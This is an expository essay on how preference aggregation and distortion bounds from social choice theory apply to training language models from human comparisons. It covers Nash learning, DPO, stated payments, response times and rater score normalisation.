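Volume provides the sizes that the Borda rule for moral theories lacked, but volume depends on how someone describes the environment. Suppose we give the robot a second button that also performs action A. This doesn't change anyone's rewards or let the robot do anything new, but policies that often choose A now fill more of the shape, so a given amount of A beats a smaller share of all policies. The Borda total is now highest when the robot spends two thirds of its time on A and one third on B. Policy aggregation with Borda therefore violates independence too, and whoever lists the robot's actions can change how it divides its time.

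## How much is lost when only rankings are known

A rule that uses only rankings can't tell a slight preference from a strong one, so it sometimes picks an option that people value much less, on average, than another. In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure of how bad this can get. If U is average utility, the *distortion* of a rule is the largest value that the ratio

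U(best option) / U(the rule's choice)

can take for any population. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best option. A distortion of 3 means that it may deliver only a third of the average utility that was available.

Suppose half of the population prefers A to B, the other half prefers B to A, and each person's utilities for the two options add up to 1. A rule that must pick one option using only these rankings picks, say, A. In the worst case, A's supporters value both options at about ½, while B's supporters value B at 1 and A at 0. The average utility is then about 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, so the rule achieves only a third of the best possible average. Tossing a coin gives an expected average of 0.5, which is two thirds of the best.

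If utilities didn't have to add up to 1, the loss would have no limit. A's supporters could value both options at 0.001, which would make B about 1,000 times better than A. Research on distortion therefore usually normalises everyone's utilities first.

### Fixed rankings

The losses grow with more options. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) bounds the distortion of plurality voting, which picks the option that the most people rank first. With m options, at least 1/m of the people rank the winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m², and no option's average can exceed 1, so the distortion is at most m². No rule that always picks a single option can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

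Borda and Condorcet rules, which many voting theorists prefer to plurality, have worse worst-case distortion. Suppose three equally large groups rank A, B and C first, and everyone ranks D second. D beats each of the others by two to one and has the highest Borda score, so both kinds of rule elect D. But if people value only their first choice, D's average utility is zero and the distortion is infinite.

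Choosing at random helps, but the loss still grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, m. Suppose there are 100 options and ten equally large groups, each with a different favourite. Any rule must give at least one of these favourites a probability of 10% or less. The group that likes it may value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while everyone else values all 100 options at 0.01 and breaks ties arbitrarily. This favourite then has an average utility of 0.109, while the rule's expected average utility is at most 0.019, so choosing the favourite would be almost 6 times better.

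Much of the later work assumes instead that people and options are points in a space, and that people prefer options closer to them. Distortion then compares average distances. Suppose A and B are two kilometres apart, half of the people live at B, and the other half live midway between them and narrowly prefer A. The average distance is 1.5 km to A and 0.5 km to B, so picking A makes the average distance three times as large as picking B. According to *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023), some rules never do worse than this, however many options there are.

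Picking a random voter's favourite is slightly better. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) describes a randomised rule with a distortion of exactly 3 − 2/n for n voters. The lowest possible distortion for randomised rules is between 2.1126, a lower bound from 2022, and 2.1441, the upper bound in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026).

These small constants depend on the strong assumption that if Ann is close to both X and Y, and Ben is close to X, then Ben can't be far from Y. This assumption can fail, because Ann and Ben can love the same poem even if only Ann likes limericks.

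### Why noisy choices help

In all these results, people always choose the option they prefer. Real annotators are less consistent, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this inconsistency is useful. In their model, each person's utilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the person chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β is the same for everyone.

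If people choose a perfect response over a worthless one 99% of the time, β is about 4.6. Someone who prefers x by 0.1 then chooses it 61% of the time. A slight preference therefore adds less to an option's share of wins than a strong one does, whereas the two look the same in a fixed ranking.

If the chance of choosing x over y rose linearly with the utility gap, the share of people who choose x would equal ½ plus a multiple of the average gap, so with enough comparisons we could always find the best option. But the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so a gap of 1 moves the probability only 4.3 times as far from 50% as a gap of 0.1 does (49 percentage points against 11).

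### A best option that nobody can find

Gölz and colleagues use this flattening to construct populations in which the data don't reveal the best option. Suppose there are 100 options and β is 4.6. About 18.7% of people value A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 81.3% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Against any other option, A wins

0.187 × 99% + 0.813 × 38.7% = 50%

of comparisons. The other options also tie with one another, because everyone is indifferent between them. Every comparison is therefore a fair coin toss. But the average utility is 0.187 for A and only 0.081 for each of the others.

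When each person makes one comparison, the data would look the same if B or any other option took A's place. Any method must give at least one of the 100 options a probability of 1% or less, and that option could be the valuable one. The method would then achieve an average utility of 0.082, when 0.187 was possible.

With more options and a weaker majority preference, the loss approaches

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

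which is 2.34 when β is 4.6 and close to β/2 when β is large. No method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller loss, even with unlimited people.

A second comparison from each person would help. If people's choices are independent given their utilities, someone who chooses A over one option will choose it over another 61% of the time, because that person is more likely to belong to the minority. Only A shows this pattern. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes results showing that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population.

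But a method has to check for such patterns, and most don't. If we raise the majority's utilities slightly above 0.1, A narrowly loses to every other option while still having by far the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same bound applies to any method that gives such an option a probability of at most 1/m, however many comparisons each person makes. Borda and maximal lotteries are both methods of this kind.

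### Nash learning and standard preference training

Nash learning from human feedback attains the bound exactly. The proof is short. When β is 4.6, a person's chance of choosing x over y is at most

½ + 1.15u(x) − 0.49u(y).

The first coefficient, β/4, is the slope of the logistic curve at its steepest point. The second, σ(β) − ½, is its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. Averaging over people replaces each utility u with the average utility U. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy, including the one with the highest average utility, so 1.15U(Nash) is at least 0.49U(best). The highest average utility is therefore at most 2.34 times that of the Nash policy.

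This argument also holds under a limit on KL divergence from the reference policy. The Nash policy still wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy within that limit.

Without a KL limit, standard preference training ends up producing the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and never more than the square of Nash learning's. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion. Their formulas give these figures:

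| Chance of choosing a perfect response over a worthless one | β | Nash learning | Standard training, at least | Standard training, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 12.0 |

More consistent choices make every guarantee worse, because they carry less information about how strong a preference is.

With a KL limit, the loss from standard training can grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 6.9 and people have these utilities:

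| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (99.7%) | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority (0.3%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.0997 | 0.003 | 0.997 |

C is by far the best response, but the reference policy almost never produces it, and the KL limit is too tight for the model to learn to produce it. The limit does allow the model to switch almost entirely to A or B, and A is 33 times better than B.

Suppose that C makes up 99.9% of the responses that annotators see. A beats C in 0.35% of comparisons and B beats C in 0.40%, so B gets a higher reward than A and standard training moves towards B. The loss approaches a factor of 33 as C becomes rarer under the reference policy. Nash learning would choose A, which wins 66% of its direct comparisons with B.

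The loss grows so quickly because majority members mistakenly choose B over C less often as β rises. As a result, an exponentially smaller minority is enough to put B ahead of A.

In this example, annotators see pairs of independently drawn responses. If developers can instead choose which responses appear together, the loss from standard training can be arbitrarily large, whatever the value of β. Gölz and colleagues see this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked language models more often than others.

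### When the comparisons match the model

The exponential loss requires annotators to compare responses that the reference policy would hardly ever write. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers this by analysing standard training with reward clipping, which restricts rewards to a fixed range.

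Their bounds depend on B, an upper limit on the log-ratio of a response's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the reference policy. For a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is proportional to βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, it is proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant. They conclude that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and that disagreement between users doesn't usually make standard training fail.

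This is a good argument for training on comparisons between the model's own responses. It is less reassuring for developers who reuse comparisons between other models' responses, because B can be large for long texts. If another model wrote a 300-word response, and each word was on average e times as likely under that model as under the reference policy, the logarithm of the ratio is 300. The bound is then far tighter than an exponential one but still too weak to be much use. Actual losses may be much smaller, though, because the bound describes the worst case.

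### The units inside the measure

Nash learning uses only people's choices, but its guarantee is about average utility, which requires a common unit across people. Limiting everyone's utilities to between 0 and 1 doesn't give them a common unit. In the 100-option example, A is the best option only if one point of the minority's utility counts for more than 0.43 points of the majority's.

The model ensures this by giving everyone the same β. But as in the earlier 60/40 example, the minority may just choose more carefully. If their β were 11.5 and their utility for A only 0.4, they would still choose A 99% of the time. A's average utility would then be 0.075, below the 0.081 of the other options, so a method that didn't select A would lose nothing. Someone who uses rankings because they doubt that people's utilities are comparable can't rely on a distortion bound to show that little is lost.

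Distortion also depends on where zero is, even though moving zero doesn't change which option has the highest average. Suppose we halve every utility in the 100-option example, add ½ and double β. Everyone makes the same choices, but the averages are now 0.594 for A and 0.541 for the others, a ratio of 1.10 instead of 2.30. The general bound rises from 2.3 to 4.6 because β has doubled, even though no method could now lose more than a factor of 2, since every utility lies between ½ and 1.

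*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) studies a measure that doesn't need a common unit. For each person, we divide the utility of an alternative by the utility of the rule's choice, then average these ratios over everyone. The rule does well if no alternative has a high average. Multiplying one person's utilities by a constant doesn't change that person's ratio. The paper proves that a randomised rule based only on rankings can keep every alternative's average below 2(1 + ln 2m), where m is the number of alternatives. For 100 alternatives, this bound is about 12.6.

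The ratios still need a meaningful zero for each person. They also treat a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 as equal to a rise from 0.5 to 1, so the measure avoids comparing units only by assuming that equal proportional gains matter equally.

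## Measuring strength of preference directly

Developers could reduce distortion by asking people how strongly they prefer one response to another. Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that even a developer trying to please only one person needs this information.

Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 writes the better poem. Two developers agree about which of any two responses to the same prompt is better, but they weigh the prompts differently:

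| | Medical question | Poem | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | Model 1 better by 10 | Model 2 better by 1 | Model 1 |
| Second developer | Model 1 better by 1 | Model 2 better by 10 | Model 2 |

Both developers would label every pair of responses the same way. A training method that uses only these labels therefore selects the same model for both, which is wrong for one of them. More labels of this kind can't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

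The argument assumes that nobody can train a model with both improvements. To check whether training involves such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 pairs of responses through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The average loss fell, but it rose on 27% of the pairs.

The labels don't show how strengths of preference compare across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all models identically if and only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant that can differ between prompts. Rewards therefore need the same unit on every prompt but not the same zero, which is unit comparability with prompts in place of evaluators.

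### Asking what people would pay

Whitfill and Slocum propose money as the unit. They hired five labellers, some undergraduates and some freelancers, to judge more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The labellers chose the better response in each pair and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. They reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing.

If w is the payment for moving from response y to response y′, the cardinal version of DPO minimises

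[λ log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)) − λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − w]².

The formula for KL-penalised training implies that the difference between the first two terms is the reward gap for which the model π would be optimal. Training therefore pushes that gap to match the payment. Ordinary DPO uses the same gap but trains the model only to get its sign right with some confidence.

The clearest test used pairs of models that differed on three prompts. Labellers judged the responses to each prompt and then said which model they preferred overall. When each model gives one response per prompt, DPO favours the model that wins more prompts, and the cardinal version favours the model with the larger total payment. In 401 trials, the cardinal version selected a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO.

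The methods disagreed in only 48 trials. The reported success rates imply that labellers were indifferent between the models in 12 of these, and that the payments identified the preferred model in 32 of the other 36. This is good evidence that people can state strengths of preference that are worth adding up. But the payment method's advantage may be somewhat overstated, because Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising.

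They also trained a language model with seven billion parameters on the real labels, with and without the payments:

| Measure | DPO | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
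| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The payments seem to have shifted the model's learning from style to substance, as intended. But random guessing would rank 50% of the pairs correctly, so neither model had learned much. The weight of the KL penalty also affected accuracy more than the labels did. When Whitfill and Slocum lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.01, accuracy was 50.0% for DPO and 65.0% with payments. When they raised it to 0.25, both fell to 34.0%. They give no margins of error for these results.

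On new pairs, the model trained on payments also predicted the payments with 56% less squared error than DPO did. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the errors would have been similar if the payments had been noise. This doesn't follow, because a model trained to minimise squared error learns at least the typical size of a payment, even from noise, and DPO isn't trained on payments.

They also argue that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution, which they think the Bradley-Terry model implies. The model doesn't imply this, because it assumes logistic noise in each choice but allows the true gaps to have any distribution across pairs.

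In a simulation, a reward model supplied the exact reward gap for every pair and then scored the results. Cardinal training reached an average reward 50% higher than DPO's, and its reward was higher after 2,000 steps than DPO's was after 14,000. These are the gains from perfect measurements, and real payments are much less exact.

### Whether a dollar means the same to everyone

The labellers only said what they would pay and didn't actually pay it. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and actual payments were not very different. The ranking of models wouldn't change if everyone exaggerated by the same factor, but it could if they exaggerated more for some subjects than for others. Labellers might well do this, since they had no use for most of the answers they were pricing. For example, someone in good health has to imagine what correct advice about a heart condition would be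 worth.

The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $100 matters 100 times as much as one worth $1. This is a reasonable approximation for small sums, but it fails for the most serious errors, because nobody can pay more than they have, however much they want to avoid fatal advice.

Even if payments perfectly measured each person's preferences, a dollar could still matter more to a poor labeller than to a rich one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation. They justify this with their theorem about multiplying rewards by a positive number, but that theorem concerns a single preference. Doing this for several people is variance normalisation, which assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall.

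This division can also remove real differences between prompts, because only one labeller judged each pair in the training data. Suppose one labeller gets three medical questions and offers $10, $20 and $30, while another gets three questions about punctuation and offers 10, 20 and 30 cents. After the division, both sets of payments become 1.22, 2.45 and 3.67. Assigning pairs to labellers at random would make this less likely.

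In one version of the task, labellers set the value of a reference improvement to 1 and stated other values relative to it, rather than in money. The final dataset combines these labels with the monetary ones. On a small set of pairs that several labellers judged, they agreed about 67% of the time, which is enough disagreement for it to matter how one labeller's scale converts to another's.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

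A less demanding approach ranks preferences by strength without measuring how much stronger one is than another. Kaufmann and colleagues do this with ResponseRank, which relies on signs of strength such as how quickly the annotator answered. It ranks each annotator's comparisons separately, so it doesn't matter if one annotator reads twice as fast as another.

Suppose an annotator made one choice quickly and another slowly, and the reward model gives the chosen responses leads of s₁ and s₂. The method treats the order as the result of two draws, in which each item's chance is proportional to the exponential of its lead. A dummy item with a lead of zero always comes last. The probability of the observed order is

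e^s₁/(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂/(e^s₂ + 1).

If the quick choice has a lead of 2 and the slow one a lead of 1, the formula gives a probability of 49%. Swapping the leads lowers it to 22%, so training pushes the quick choice's lead above the slow one's. The dummy item keeps both leads positive. With only one comparison, the formula becomes e^s/(e^s + 1) for a lead of s, which is the Bradley-Terry probability.

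Under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of all the gaps between options by size is enough to determine one person's utilities on an interval scale, that is, up to a choice of unit and zero. It can't show how one person's unit compares with another's, because an annotator with only mild preferences will still rank one gap as the largest.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signs of strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. They compared each with ordinary Bradley-Terry training across 30 random divisions of the data:

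- Ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. It matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs.
- Ranking them by whether the annotator called the preference slight or clear raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41).
- Response times didn't help. Annotators also had to explain their choices and fill in other ratings, which may have obscured how long the choice itself took.

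Agreement did best, but it isn't cheap because it takes four people per pair. It is also a choice frequency, so like a Bradley-Terry gap, it doesn't measure how much a difference matters. Since RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model picks the right answer, the gain doesn't show that the gap sizes improved.

The result for slight and clear preferences is the more direct test of whether asking people how strongly they prefer something helps, because it adds a grade to the same choices. The gain was small, partly because the method learns only from pairs with different grades and one grade was much more common than the other. Together with the results for payments, this suggests that graded labels can help, but that not every kind of grade is likely to bring a large improvement.

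### Response times as a measure of utility

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to estimate how strong each preference is, not just which option is preferred. They assume the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person's leaning between two options fluctuates randomly while drifting towards the preferred one at speed v, the difference in utility between the two. The person chooses when the leaning reaches a threshold, b for one option or −b for the other.

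The chance of choosing the first option is σ(2bv), so if we ignore time we get a Bradley-Terry model with a choice sharpness of 2b. The average response time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), which is shorter for stronger preferences. This is enough to separate the two populations in the earlier 60/40 example, which no method could distinguish from anonymous choices alone. With a threshold of ½, so that sharpness is 1, they look like this:

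| Population | A's share of choices | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 0.14 | 53.6% | 0.25 |
| 60% prefer A by 2, and 40% prefer B by 4 | 53.6% | 0.16 |

Echenique and colleagues first estimate the threshold from how rarely people answer very quickly. They then multiply each choice, counted as 1 or −1, by a weight that depends on its response time. For very quick answers, halving the time roughly doubles the weight. The average of these weighted choices converges to the average utility gap, even if each person makes only one choice. In this model, the distortion therefore falls to 1.

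The result assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which is equivalent to assuming that everyone has the same choice sharpness. If the 40% in the table had a higher threshold instead of a stronger preference, the method would misjudge them. The drift-diffusion model also assumes that everyone's random movement is the same size. Someone with half as much random movement and half the threshold would produce the same choices and response times as someone who cares twice as much. Response times therefore provide a common unit only if the random movement is assumed to be the same size for everyone.

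Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They represented the average preference as a direction that shows how people trade money against delay. Their target was the average of separate Bradley-Terry fits to each person, so people who chose more consistently influenced it more. With 5,000 choices, their estimate was about 4° from the target, compared with 6° to 7° for an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. Nobody has shown a similar improvement for language-model responses, where the time people take to choose also depends on how long the responses take to read.

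### Asking the same person twice

As in the earlier 100-option example, a second choice from the same person can add information. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) represent each person's preferences as a vector θ of feature weights. A response's utility is the sum of its features, weighted by θ.

They first prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the average arrow, and therefore the response with the highest average utility. Suppose we ask each person to compare two responses that differ in a random direction q, and record q if they prefer the response further along it and zero otherwise. Averaged over random directions, the result is a constant times the person's arrow θ. With two features the constant is 1/π for everyone, so averaging over people and multiplying by π gives the average arrow.

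This is consistent with the earlier result that anonymous choices don't determine average utility, because Ge and colleagues give every arrow a length of one. If responses differ equally in all directions, this gives everyone's utilities the same variance, so the method assumes the common unit instead of measuring it. The developer must also be able to produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction.

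Asking each person for a second comparison shows how people's preferences differ. Imagine one population in which half the people love jokes and half hate them, and another in which half love long answers and half hate them. Any single comparison splits both populations evenly, and every response has the same average utility. If we ask each person about two different jokes, their two answers match in the first population but not in the second. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person determine the entire distribution of preferences. A developer can then avoid responses that divide people, for example by scoring each response by its average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation across people.

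One graded answer can replace the two comparisons. If we ask whether people strongly prefer the joke, half of the first population will say yes and nobody in the second will. This works for almost any definition of "strongly", as long as everyone uses the same one. If people use different thresholds, we again face the problem of comparing their scales. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, asking people to choose the best of three responses can also identify the distribution, under suitable assumptions.

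### Using scores when nobody knows the scales

Developers can calibrate a language-model judge on hundreds of labelled responses, but a person who rates one or two items provides too little data for calibration. John Langford, programme chair of a major machine-learning conference in 2012, reported that normalising reviewers' scores generally did significant harm. Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that such scores can be useful beyond their order, contrary to what many researchers conclude.

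In the simplest case, two raters score two items, one each. Neither rater compares the items, so a rule that uses only rankings can't do better than a coin toss. Suppose A is the better item. Rater 1 is lenient and would give A a 9 and B an 8, while rater 2 is strict and would give A a 4 and B a 2. We don't know this, and see only one score from each rater.

Choosing the item with the higher score doesn't help, because that is always rater 1's item. Wang and Shah instead choose it with a probability that increases with its lead. On a ten-point scale, we could choose it with probability ½ + d/20, where d is the lead:

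| Who scores which item | A's score | B's score | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 scores A, rater 2 scores B | 9 | 2 | 85% |
| Rater 2 scores A, rater 1 scores B | 4 | 8 | 30% |

If a coin toss decides who scores which item, the overall chance of choosing A is 57.5%. The rule works because the lenient rater's item leads by more when it is the better item.

The theorem requires that both assignments of raters to items be equally likely, that each rater's score strictly increase with the item's true quality, and that the rule choose at random, picking the higher-scored item with a probability that strictly increases with its lead. The increasing functions can otherwise take any form. The chance of success stays above 50% even if someone who knows the rule chooses the raters' scoring functions to defeat it.

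With the rule above, the exact gain over a coin toss is (g₁ + g₂)/40, where g₁ and g₂ are the gaps the two raters would put between A and B. Here that is (1 + 2)/40, or 7.5 percentage points. The gain has no guaranteed minimum. If both gaps were only 0.01, it would be 0.05 percentage points.

The randomness is necessary. A rule that always chooses the higher score is right only half the time when one rater's scores are always higher. Any other rule without randomness must sometimes choose the lower score, for instance when one item gets a 7 and the other a 3. If both raters would give the better item the 7 and the worse one the 3, that rule is wrong in at least one of the two assignments of items to raters.

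The randomised rule protects against every possible distortion, but it is less accurate than comparing scores when the raters share a scale. If both would give A a 9 and B an 8, choosing the higher score is always right, but the randomised rule chooses A only 55% of the time. Wang and Shah found a similar trade-off in simulations with a slightly different rule, which was right just over 60% of the time when the raters shared a scale and about 55% when one of them added a constant to every score. A developer who has good reason to think that raters use the scale similarly should therefore just compare the scores.

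The mean and median are still unreliable with more raters. If one rater's scores are high enough, whichever item that rater scores will have the higher mean. Wang and Shah instead pair the raters at random, apply their rule to each pair and take a majority vote. This method is always more likely than a coin toss to pick the better item.

They also extend the result to longer lists, where rankings do contain information. Each rater scores two items, and the method starts with an order that agrees with every rater's comparison. It then applies the randomised rule to some neighbouring items whose order the comparisons leave open. If all true orders are equally likely beforehand, the method has a better chance of recovering the whole order than any method that uses only rankings.

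These results don't conflict with the theorems of Arrow and Sen, because the randomised rule depends on the units of the scores. Doubling one rater's scores changes the rule's probabilities, but the guarantee still holds. The guarantee also requires a true order that both raters' scores follow. If rater 1 would score A higher by g₁ and rater 2 would score B higher by g₂, the chance of choosing A is ½ + (g₁ − g₂)/40. The rule therefore favours the option preferred by the rater with the wider gap, as adding their scores would.
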